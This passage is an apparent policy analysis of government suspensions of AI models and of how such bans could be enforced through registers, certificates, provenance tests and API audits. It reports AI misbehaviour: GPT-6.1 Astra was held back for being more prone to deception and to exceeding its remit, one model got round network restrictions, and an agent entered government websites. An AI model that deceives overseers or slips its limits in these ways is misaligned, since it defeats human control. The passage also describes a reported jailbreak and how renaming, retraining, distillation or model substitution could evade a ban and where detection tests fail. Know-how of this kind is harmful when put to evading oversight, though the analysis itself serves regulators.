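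Other companies can learn from a penalty even when no standard is published, but what they learn may have little to do with safety. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide to the order, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. This is sensible because a developer with such checks could keep its American customers during a similar ban. But the checks would limit the developer's losses without making the model safer.

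OpenAI's next release is only weak evidence of general deterrence. In late June, less than two weeks after the order on Fable 5, the White House asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first, and OpenAI agreed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the order. The order therefore can't have started that cooperation, though it may have made OpenAI readier to agree.

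OpenAI criticized the arrangement but accepted it as the quickest way to a wider release. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* quotes the company's complaint that such limits keep the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend networks.

According to Axios' source, the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 was about as capable as Mythos. If capability alone brings a restriction, a developer can't avoid one by testing more carefully. Anthropic says it doubled the staff working on the relevant safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5, and that testers inside and outside the company spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards. If that is true, the government stopped a developer that had taken considerable care, which is what Polinsky and Shavell wanted to prevent when they argued for punishing only the careless.

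Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, thinks the government's approach might be worse than a formal licensing system. A law would at least make officials publish their reasons and give companies a way to appeal, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private. Londoño concludes that companies which refuse the supposedly voluntary tests can expect retaliation. But Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 and, by the official's account, refused to hold the model back. Other developers may reasonably conclude that they should do whatever officials ask, not just accept tests.

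That would change where developers spend their money. Suppose a developer believes that good relations with the Commerce Department reduce the chance of a ban by 3 percentage points each month, and that better testing doesn't affect it. If a ban would cost the developer $133 million, as in the earlier example, it should be willing to spend up to about $4 million a month on those relations and nothing extra on testing.

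RUSI expects the burden to fall unevenly. Without a common standard, each company has to negotiate alone, and a company that the government has just called a supply-chain risk is in a weak position to refuse. RUSI also expects foreign governments and companies to turn to their own models or open-weight ones, because they have seen that Washington can cut off its allies overnight. If they do, later American orders will reach fewer users.

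The scale that Anthropic and its partners are drafting could fill part of the gap. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. It would probably score low on the second too, but it might score high on the third because it seems to have needed little more than a plain request.

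A published scale would let developers work out in advance which jailbreaks to fix first. But they won't know what brings a suspension unless the government adopts the scale and says which score is too high. The companies writing the scale would also be judged by it, so somebody else should set that limit.

### Countries that blocked a chatbot within their borders

Other governments have blocked chatbots only within their own countries, over privacy or illegal images rather than the risk of catastrophe. They were usually much clearer with the company about what they wanted.

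Italy acted first, in March 2023, after a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details. Popchanovska and colleagues recount that the data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data and gave it 20 days to report what it had done. OpenAI switched ChatGPT off in Italy but maintained that it complied with European privacy law. As with Fable 5, the company found it could comply only by shutting down more than the authority had restricted.

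The authority then published its demands, including a clearer privacy notice, a way for people to object to the use of their data for training, and age checks. OpenAI met enough of them to return on 28 April, after four weeks. It offered the new objection form across Europe but asked only Italian users about their age at login. In the same week, OpenAI gave users worldwide an option to keep their chats out of training. It said it had been working on this for months, so it is unclear whether Italy's action hastened the change.

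In December 2024 the Italian authority also fined OpenAI €15 million over its handling of personal data, but a court in Rome later annulled the fine. The block had brought changes within a month, whereas the fine took well over a year to impose. This fits the evidence from drink-driving laws that quick penalties work better than slow ones, although a clear list of demands probably also helped the block work.

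Two countries restricted the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek within a few weeks of each other, both over personal data. In January 2025 DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, with no end date, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. Unlike ChatGPT, DeepSeek did not return within weeks.

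In South Korea, DeepSeek admitted that it had paid too little attention to local privacy law and agreed in February to suspend new downloads. People who already had the app could keep using it. The Korean regulator found that DeepSeek had sent personal data abroad without consent, including users' prompts, which went to a company in Beijing. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts and let users opt out of having their text used for training. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after about ten weeks. The regulator could demand these changes only for people in South Korea.

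The product was the same in both countries, so the difference in outcome probably came from DeepSeek's willingness to deal with the regulator. A ban gives a company a reason to change only if the company wants to return to that market and accepts that the regulator can keep it out. The milder Korean measure may have helped, since DeepSeek still had users there to lose.

In January 2026, Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to create sexual images of real people, including children. Both governments wanted effective safeguards. Musk's social network X, where Grok runs, first limited the image tool on X to paying users, then said it had stopped Grok from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Malaysia restored access after 12 days. Indonesia did so after about three weeks, on the condition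 that it could block Grok again.

X announced that change for users everywhere, not only in the two countries. But authorities in Britain, the European Union and California were putting pressure on the company at the same time, and any of them was a bigger threat to its business than losing Indonesia and Malaysia. The change also did not fully work. Journalists who tested Grok in early February could still get it to produce some sexualised images of people who had not consented.

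A company has more reason to keep a change local if it annoys users. An age check puts some people off, so OpenAI gained little from adding one where nobody had asked for it. X was in trouble in many countries at once for producing sexual images of real people, which made a single worldwide rule more attractive. A regulator in a small market may therefore get a worldwide change most easily when it demands something other governments also want.

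### A model that OpenAI held back without an order

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". No government had publicly ordered the company to stop.

If general deterrence worked, it might look like this. OpenAI also announced the decision and gave a reason, which is unusual. But a company that acted out of fear of a ban would have little to gain by admitting it, so we can't tell from the stated reason whether that fear drove the decision.

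OpenAI's explanation was that GPT-6.1 had failed its tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do (Jackson, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, 2026). The company had slowed down before because of its own findings. In August it expanded safety testing of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Later that month it paused some of its work on models, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to carry on (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

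OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after strengthening its protections. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that this was its first model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability. Within four weeks, OpenAI had released one model that it considered dangerous and held back another. The test results explain this difference more easily than a general fear of the government does, because a company can restrict what users ask of a capable model, but it is harder to guard against a model that misleads the people supervising it.

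But the pressure on OpenAI had also grown during September. The company had to apologise to Australia for the June breach, in which its agent entered four government websites. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI cancels launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after critical security issues*, adds that OpenAI had recently halted training of its most advanced systems after a model got round network restrictions. Florida was seeking a court injunction, and its attorney general argued that AI development should not continue without better safeguards. An executive who remembered Fable 5 could reasonably have feared that one more incident would bring a ban.

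Ordinary business reasons might also have been enough for OpenAI to cancel the model. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was expected to be much better at handling tasks without human help. But few businesses would leave a system unsupervised if it sometimes misreported what it had done. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a scandal would have made that harder.

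Jackson doubts that the cancellation was a publicity stunt, because investors had been reacting badly to news of safety problems. Some people will still suspect one, since calling a model too dangerous to release makes it sound powerful. But the cancellation came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when some users were promising to switch to Anthropic, so a stunt would have hurt OpenAI's business.

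Test results seem the most likely main reason, but outside pressure may have influenced how strictly OpenAI read them. To separate the two, an investigator would need to know when the company set its "bar". If OpenAI wrote it down before the summer's incidents and GPT-6.1 fell below it, the company's own rules are a sufficient explanation. If OpenAI raised the bar in September, fear of regulators, courts or bad publicity becomes a more likely reason. Comparing companies would also help, because if the threat of an American order was the reason, American developers should have become more cautious after June than developers outside the US government's reach.

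Even a sincere decision to hold back a model may not last, and the company can reverse it without asking anyone. OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it worked on the faults. Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to hold the model back but shouldn't have been the one to decide, because its competitors have strong reasons to take advantage of any delay.

### How far these cases can be generalised

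The table puts the cases side by side. Only GPT-6.1 involved no known request or order from a government.

| Case | Trigger | Length | What changed | Reach and durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Data breach and privacy concerns | 4 weeks | Privacy notice, right to object, age checks | Partly extended to Europe; a court annulled the later fine |
| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | Company denied that EU law applied | No end date | App left Italian app stores | Italy only |
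| DeepSeek in South Korea, 2025 | Handling of personal data | About 10 weeks, new downloads only | Stopped sending prompts to a company in Beijing; training opt-out | Required only in South Korea |
| Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia, 2026 | Sexual images of real people | About 3 weeks and 12 days | Limits on editing photos of real people | Announced worldwide; testers still got some images |
| Fable 5, 2026 | Reported jailbreak | 18 days | New classifier, promises on testing and reporting | Worldwide; effect on later models unknown |
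| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Capability close to that of Mythos | About 3 weeks at most | Launch limited to approved partners | Ended with the wider release |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Failed internal tests | Launch cancelled | Model held back | Base model kept for later versions |

In most of these cases, the company changed something and the service returned within three months. These cases probably make suspension look more effective than it is, because a government's dispute with a famous company gets news coverage, as does the settlement, while a block on an obscure app that nobody bothers to negotiate over gets little. Such a block may last for years without improving anything. The Italian order against DeepSeek may be more typical than the table suggests.

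The publicly known cases can also leave out successes. If an official phones a developer and the developer quietly delays a launch, the public may never hear of it. The request over GPT-5.6 became public through an internal memo and an unnamed source, and other requests may not have leaked.

A company could also make most of the changes in the table in a few weeks. Governments may have restored access because companies had made quick, visible changes, such as adding a form or blocking a known technique, even though they had not done the slower work of fixing the model's underlying faults. If so, the length of a ban is a poor measure of how much safer the system became.

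A researcher could use the public incident data to pair incidents that led to a ban with similar ones that did not, then compare how often the same fault returned in each group. As a first step, Popchanovska and colleagues propose linking the responses they classified to later outcomes such as repeat incidents. With so few bans to study, the answer would be rough, but it would help show whether companies fix these faults because of a ban or would have fixed them anyway once they became public.

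## Keeping a suspended AI system from operating in another form

Anthropic switched off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the June 2026 order. A less cooperative developer could have put their underlying model back on sale under a third name and argued that the order didn't mention it. Whether this would break an order depends on what the authority has suspended.

### What a ban applies to

A suspension order can cover a model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that the model learns in training and that its developer stores as a file. It can cover a product, which combines weights with safeguards, an interface and a brand. It can also bar every model that has a particular capability, such as writing code to exploit software flaws, or bar a company from offering any AI system to others. The table shows the result if a court reads each definition literally.

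| What happens after the ban | Weights | Product | Capability | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer renames the system | Covered | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| The developer lightly retrains and renames a copy | Missed | Missed | Covered if the ability remains | Covered |
| Another firm sells the same weights | Covered | Missed | Covered | Missed |
| The developer uses the weights only in-house | Covered | Missed | Covered | Missed |
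| A different model has the same dangerous ability | Missed | Missed | Covered | Covered only if the same company offers it |

A ban on a named product is the easiest to write but also the easiest to evade. It can also be too broad, because it keeps a repaired model offline if the name hasn't changed. A ban on weights fails once the developer retrains the model even slightly, because the retrained weights are a different file. A ban on the company would have taken every Claude model offline in June over a fault in one, and it wouldn't have stopped another firm from running the same weights.

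A ban on a capability covers all five cases, but also many systems nobody meant to ban. For example, a literal ban on the ability to write the exploit code in the Amazon report would have removed every model Anthropic tested, even its small Haiku 4.5.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026), a proposal for licensing AI systems, defines a deployment as a combination of six things: the model, its data, the actions it can take, human oversight, technical controls such as a shutdown mechanism, and the intended use. Under this definition, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model but differ in their controls and intended use. An agent that can enter government websites may share a model with a harmless chatbot and differ mainly in the actions it can take. Separating these parts helps an authority identify which one is at fault. If the fault is in the controls, the same model can return with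 better ones, whereas a fault in the model affects every product built on it.

If the fault is in the model, a workable order might suspend the listed uses of the named weights and anything derived from them, whoever runs them, until somebody shows that the fault is gone. This would cover renamed versions, retrained copies and copies sold by other companies. Whether to list in-house use depends on the danger. Customers can't jailbreak a model kept in-house, but an unreleased model can still do damage, as the Hugging Face hack showed. A different model with the same ability should need its own finding, because its developer may have better safeguards and has broken no rule.

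The word "derived" is hard to define in such an order. A model retrained for a day is plainly a copy of the original, but one retrained for a year on new data may have little in common with it, and there is no natural line between the two. *Distillation*, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one, is even harder to classify, because the new model gains some of the old model's abilities but none of its weights. Those drafting the order have to specify whether a distilled model counts as derived.

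### How people keep using a suspended system

Most leading commercial models run on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control. If the developer and its partners all switch a model off, nobody can resell access to it. Resale is a problem mainly when a ban covers only some users or countries, as the June order did on paper.

OpenAI and Anthropic already prohibit use from China, and the scale of evasion shows how poorly a territorial ban can work. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security firm Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning, and that the count later passed 80,000. The developer sees only the relay, not the person using it. The first 10,867 relays were spread over 457 networks, none of which hosted more than about 11% of them, so closing one host would achieve little. These figures count servers, not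 users, and some relays may be nearly idle. But access is sold openly. In one Beijing office building, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude and similar services, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*.

Researchers use such resellers too. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced 17 unofficial services through the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 have since closed. Like the smallest hauliers, these sellers have little to lose and are hard to find again.

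Many of these resellers may not sell the models they advertise. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested 24 model offerings from three of the services, and 11 (46%) failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. An advertisement for a suspended model is weak evidence that anyone is still running it, because the buyer may be getting a cheaper model under the same name.

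Some cloud partners may hold a model's weights themselves, and O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to "carefully address" such arrangements. A partner with its own copy can keep offering the model to its customers after the developer shuts down its own service. To prevent this, either the suspension order or the partner's contract with the developer has to require the partner to stop too.

An app built on a suspended model usually breaks or switches to another model when access ends. It can keep using the suspended model only if its maker has a copy of the weights, and then its users may not know which model they are using.

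Copies spread quickly once a model's weights are public. For one experiment in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) collected popular small models from Hugging Face and ended up with 383 that other people had derived from existing ones. Users may also ignore licence terms. Nikolić and colleagues mention reports that people used one of Meta's Llama models for military work that its licence forbade. People can also leak closed models, as somebody did with a large model from the French company Mistral.

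Finally, Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that when an organisation withdraws an AI system, the system's categories, scores and procedures often remain in use. For example, a bank could stop using a suspended model to rate borrowers but leave the old ratings in its customer files, where loan officers keep reading them. The suspension would prevent new rating mistakes but would not correct the existing ones.

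Frimpong's best-documented case is the Dutch tax authority, which used a self-learning algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. In 2021, two years after the authority stopped using the algorithm, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. This is good evidence that the harm lasts, but weaker evidence that officials kept deciding cases as the algorithm had. Frimpong also suspects lasting effects at Amazon, which dropped a hiring tool that marked down women's CVs, but concedes that nobody has documented any.

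### Registers, certificates and successor rules

An authority can't enforce a ban on systems it doesn't know about, so enforcement would start with a register. Each entry would give the system an identifier and list its owner, its permitted uses, the model it came from, and a *hash* of its weights. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one number in the file almost certainly changes the code.

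Next, Saparning proposes that the authority digitally sign a certificate for each approved deployment, listing its scope, any conditions, an expiry date and a revocation status. A cloud company's computers could check the certificate before starting the system and again every hour, much as a browser checks a website's certificate. To suspend the system, the authority would change the certificate's status, and every operator that checks would stop running the system within about an hour, without officials having to find and phone each one. If an official forgot to renew a certificate, it would lapse.

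Nobody has tried Saparning's scheme, and it needs work. It would approve a deployment if the lowest of five scores is above a threshold. One of the scores is risk, defined as the likelihood and severity of harm, so taken literally, the rule makes it easier for a more dangerous system to pass. Saparning presumably intends a high score to mean low risk.

If cloud companies may run only certified systems, they can't run a retrained copy of a suspended system until the authority approves it. Banning only the systems on a list of hashes would be much easier to evade, because a trivial change to a model's weights gives it a new hash. However, requiring certification amounts to licensing, which most AI systems don't need today. A government could limit the requirement to the most capable models and exempt the thousands of small, harmless ones.

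Certificates also need somebody to check them. Cloud companies, app stores and model-sharing sites could be required to block a suspended system within a set time, confirm that they have, and report attempts to put it back. Each can block only some of the system's use. Removing an app from a store leaves it on the phones of people who already have it, as happened with DeepSeek in Korea. A cloud company can easily switch off a model it sells as a service, but it often doesn't know what a customer has loaded onto rented machines, and inspecting every customer's files would be a serious intrusion.

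Developers would need to keep a record of everyone who holds a copy of the weights, with the date and purpose. After a suspension order, each holder would confirm that it had deleted or locked its copy. Full compliance becomes less likely as the number of holders grows. If each has a 98% chance of complying on time, the chance that all of them do is 82% with ten holders and 13% with 100.

A successor rule would extend the suspension to later versions. It could be based on the "substantial continuity" test for American trucking companies, which depends on what a new business does as well as who legally owns it. For a model, the relevant factors might be whether it was derived from the suspended weights, whether the same people trained it on the same data, whether it has the same fault, and whether the company offers it to the same customers as a replacement. In the EU, penalty points for fishing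 violations stay with a boat after it is sold. Similarly, a suspension could continue to apply when another firm buys the model's weights.

A successor rule must also allow the suspension to be lifted, because the repaired version of a suspended model is itself a successor. OpenAI planned to fix GPT-6.1 by building on the same base model. If the rule permanently banned every descendant, a developer would have no reason to repair a model and would have to start again from scratch. A reasonable compromise is to presume that a descendant has the fault, and to lift the suspension once independent testers fail to find it. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, which knows the most about the model and wants to sell it again.

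### Testing whether one model comes from another

A developer may deny that its new model descends from the suspended one. A *model provenance test* is a statistical way to settle that.

Nikolić and colleagues designed a test of whether a suspect model comes from a suspended one, using only the models' responses to prompts. They give both models the same short random prompts and count how often the two choose the same next word or word fragment. Because unrelated models also agree sometimes, they measure the suspect's agreement with a set of *control* models that it certainly doesn't come from. For each control, the *null hypothesis* (the assumption being tested) is that the suspect agrees with the suspended model no more often than with that control. The test reports a match only if this hypothesis is rejected for every control.

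Suppose an inspector sends 1,000 prompts, and the suspect agrees with the suspended model on 420 of them but with the closest control on only 300. If the true rates of agreement were equal, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a million tries. If the counts were 320 and 300, the gap would occur by chance about one time in six, and the test result would be no match.

Nikolić and colleagues set the error level at 5%, adjusted for the number of controls. This limits the risk that an unlucky choice of prompts makes a difference appear where none exists, but not the risk of wrongly flagging an independent model that really resembles the suspended one, perhaps because both developers trained on similar data.

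They tried the test on two collections that together contain more than 600 models. In the table, *precision* is the share of reported matches that were correct, and *recall* is the share of derived models that the test found.

| Prompts per model | Precision, 1–4 billion parameters | Recall, 1–4 billion parameters | Precision, under 1 billion | Recall, under 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
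| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Using more prompts finds more copies but also produces more false accusations, because the test begins to detect faint resemblances between unrelated models. The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls picked at random, fewer than 10% of the accusations among the smaller models were correct. The test can miss a heavily retrained copy, because retraining gradually makes its answers less like its parent's. All of the models tested are far smaller than those a government is likely to suspend.

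A newer test, described in *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026), checks whether a suspect model shares the original model's unusual mistakes. It starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and picks 40 that the original consistently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model rarely does. If the suspect model makes the same mistakes, it probably inherited them. In one comparison, a retrained version of the original matched the original's answers on 39 of the 40 questions, and an unrelated model matched them on 10.

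Across 770 pairs of models, this test found 87.8% of the related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of the unrelated ones. Four earlier tests, including the one by Nikolić and colleagues, found between 7% and 19% of the related pairs at the same false-alarm rate. That comparison makes the older tests look worse than they are, because Zhang, Safronov and Martin often prompted the original model with plain text and the suspect model through a chat format, which makes tests that compare wording less reliable. When they used plain text for both, the best older test found 82% of the related pairs and theirs found 90%.

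*Stemma* also found 93.5% of related pairs, at the same 1% false-alarm rate, when models ran behind the kinds of instructions and search tools that an app might add. Putting a suspended model inside an app would therefore not hide it from this test, at least if the app's maker wasn't trying to defeat the test.

A 1% false-alarm rate is still too high for a wide search. Suppose an authority tests 1,000 models, ten of which descend from the suspended one. It will find about nine of the ten but also flag about ten unrelated models, so roughly half of the accused developers will have done nothing wrong. Zhang, Safronov and Martin warn against using the score as the only basis for enforcement. They and Nikolić and colleagues also assume that nobody has altered the suspect model to avoid detection, which is unlikely to hold when a company is evading a ban.

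### Comparing the weights directly

An authority that can demand the weights can get much stronger evidence. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test based on the random numbers from which training begins. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small units, and their order depends on the random start. The 17th unit in a retrained copy usually still resembles the 17th unit in the original, but there is no reason for this to happen if two developers train their models separately. The test pairs each unit with its closest match in the other model and checks whether the paired units are in the same positions. The null hypothesis is that the two models began from separate random starts.

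Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with a probability of error too small for a computer to store in the usual format. One copy had been trained on a further 750 billion *tokens* (words or word fragments), more than a third of the amount used in its parent's original training. The test also confirmed that the leaked Mistral model came from Meta's Llama 2.

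To check for false accusations, they trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and the test did not link them. Tests that compare models' answers are less reliable in this case. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared the outputs of 32 models and found that independently trained models that had learned from identical data scored 0.48 for similarity, higher than models retrained from a common base (0.39) or models with no known relationship (0.22). An output fingerprint can therefore wrongly suggest that two models came from the same base model when they only share training data.

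The exact version of the weights test fails if somebody deliberately rearranges a copy's internal layout, so Zhu and colleagues built a second version. It doesn't give an exact probability, but it separated all the related pairs of models from the unrelated ones. It also recognised a copy after they replaced one of its layers and retrained that layer from scratch. They tested this on each of the 32 layers separately, but not on all of them at once.

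Researchers have also begun to compare how well fingerprints survive retraining. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that two existing fingerprints based on weights weakened clearly on some heavily retrained models, while its new method still matched almost perfectly. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a model from how it refuses harmful requests. This fingerprint survives ordinary retraining, compression and merging with other models, but is vulnerable to attacks that break the model's safety training. That is a serious weakness for enforcing a ban, because an authority would most want to find copies without safeguards.

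None of this settles the problem of distillation, in which a model is trained on another model's answers. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent because it starts from its own random weights. Wu and colleagues tested five models that DeepSeek made by training existing models on answers from its R1 system. Their fingerprint ranked the correct base model first or second every time, but the base is the model DeepSeek retrained, not R1. If a government had suspended R1, this result would point to the wrong model. The developer's training records would probably be better evidence than any of these tests.

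*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for identifying a model's relatives when it has several. The method returns a set of models that includes every true relative with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A set is more useful to an investigation than a single name, because a suspect model may resemble the suspended one only because both descend from the same older model.

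An authority could use the question-based tests to decide whom to investigate and then compare weights before it punishes anyone. An innocent developer flagged by mistake would then face an inspection rather than lose its business. The authority would need the legal power to demand weights and a secure place to keep them.

### Checking which model a service really runs

A company might also register an approved model and secretly run the suspended one behind the same interface. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, developed a test for services that don't run the model they claim to. The examiner runs the claimed model on a separate computer and measures how unlikely each of the service's answers would be if that model had written it. Honest services use different settings, which make all their answers somewhat more or less unlikely, so the test first corrects for that. If too many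 answers still look very unlikely, the service is probably using another model for at least some requests.

An audit of 200 requests with this check cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes of computing. On 26 honest services, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the answers with those of another model, the check detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups.

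The test did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, which is the case that matters most for a ban. On short answers, it detected a 10% substitution only 33% or 42% of the time, depending on who hosted the old release. On long answers from one of the hosts, it almost never detected the substitution, even when a quarter of the answers came from the old release. If a regulator suspended version 6 and approved a repaired version 6.1, a company that secretly kept using version 6 for some requests might well pass.

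The test can also flag honest services. One service openly adds its own hidden instructions to every request, as many apps do, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The ordinary honest service with the 6.9% false-alarm rate would still be wrongly flagged three or four times a year if an inspector checked it every week. The examiner also needs the approved model's weights, which a developer of closed models would have to hand over.

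### Whether developers are ready to withdraw a model

All of these measures are easier if the developer cooperates. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues listed reasons it might not want to: withdrawing a model costs revenue, damages the company's reputation, and may lead customers to sue. A company that withdraws a model out of caution may also fall behind a competitor that doesn't.

They recommend that a developer prepare long before an incident by deciding what would trigger a restriction and who has the authority to order one, writing the right to restrict access into its contracts, and agreeing with customers on a substitute. After an incident, the developer should restrict access, warn customers and agencies, make the repair, and review what went wrong.

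Events in 2026 suggest that developers are now more technically able than willing to shut down their systems. Anthropic cut off every user of Fable 5 when the order arrived, but its chief executive had reportedly resisted requests to do so voluntarily. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 on its own initiative, which was easier because no customer was using it yet. Two companies are too few to show how the industry would behave. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to have the technical ability to shut down their systems, but a company with a working switch could still fight in court against using it.

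A ban can harm the users who depend on a model more than it harms the developer. Suppose a hospital receives 300 referral letters a day and uses a model to summarise them. Without the model, its staff can process only 120 a day, so after an 18-day suspension like Fable 5's, 3,240 letters would be waiting. If a second model were ready and allowed staff to process 250 a day, the backlog would be 900. Frimpong adds that staff who have relied on a system for years may have lost some of the skill to work without it, as earlier research on automation also describes. A hospital could check for this by working without the model for one day every few months.

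A regulator can reduce the disruption from a suspension by letting critical users keep access, as in O'Brien and colleagues' scenario. But every exemption keeps the suspended system's weights running somewhere, and an exempt customer's account becomes valuable to people who resell access. Exemptions are safer if the regulator limits them to named organisations and particular tasks, and ends them on a fixed date.

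### Where enforcement ends for open-weight models

When a model's weights are public, a government can order a website to stop offering the download, stop cloud companies from selling access, and punish businesses that build the model into products. These measures don't reach the copies that people already have. If someone runs a copy without offering it to others, the government has no service to test.

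Action against cloud companies and other businesses might still end most ordinary use. If 90% of an open model's users reach it through hosting services, blocking those services would stop nearly all of them, at least until some download a copy. But anyone planning a cyberattack has good reason to be among the other 10%, so the harm may fall by much less than 90%.

The main proposal is therefore to act before release. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers of the most capable models to keep control over access, which means not publishing weights they may later need to withdraw. A developer could also offer a model through its own service first and publish the weights only after some months without a serious incident. If a model has a 5% chance of containing a serious fault, and 80% of such faults are found in that time, the chance of publishing a faulty model falls to about 1%. Researchers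 and small firms would lose some months of free use. The delay also won't reveal faults that appear only after outsiders retrain the model, so the developer would have to test for those separately.

Once a model has been released, information is the most useful tool left. Nikolić and colleagues suggest using provenance tests to find models derived from a faulty one, so that their owners can withdraw, retrain or strengthen them. This helps with owners who want to be safe, but to guard against the others, a government has to protect the likely targets, for example by getting software companies to fix the flaws that the model is good at finding.
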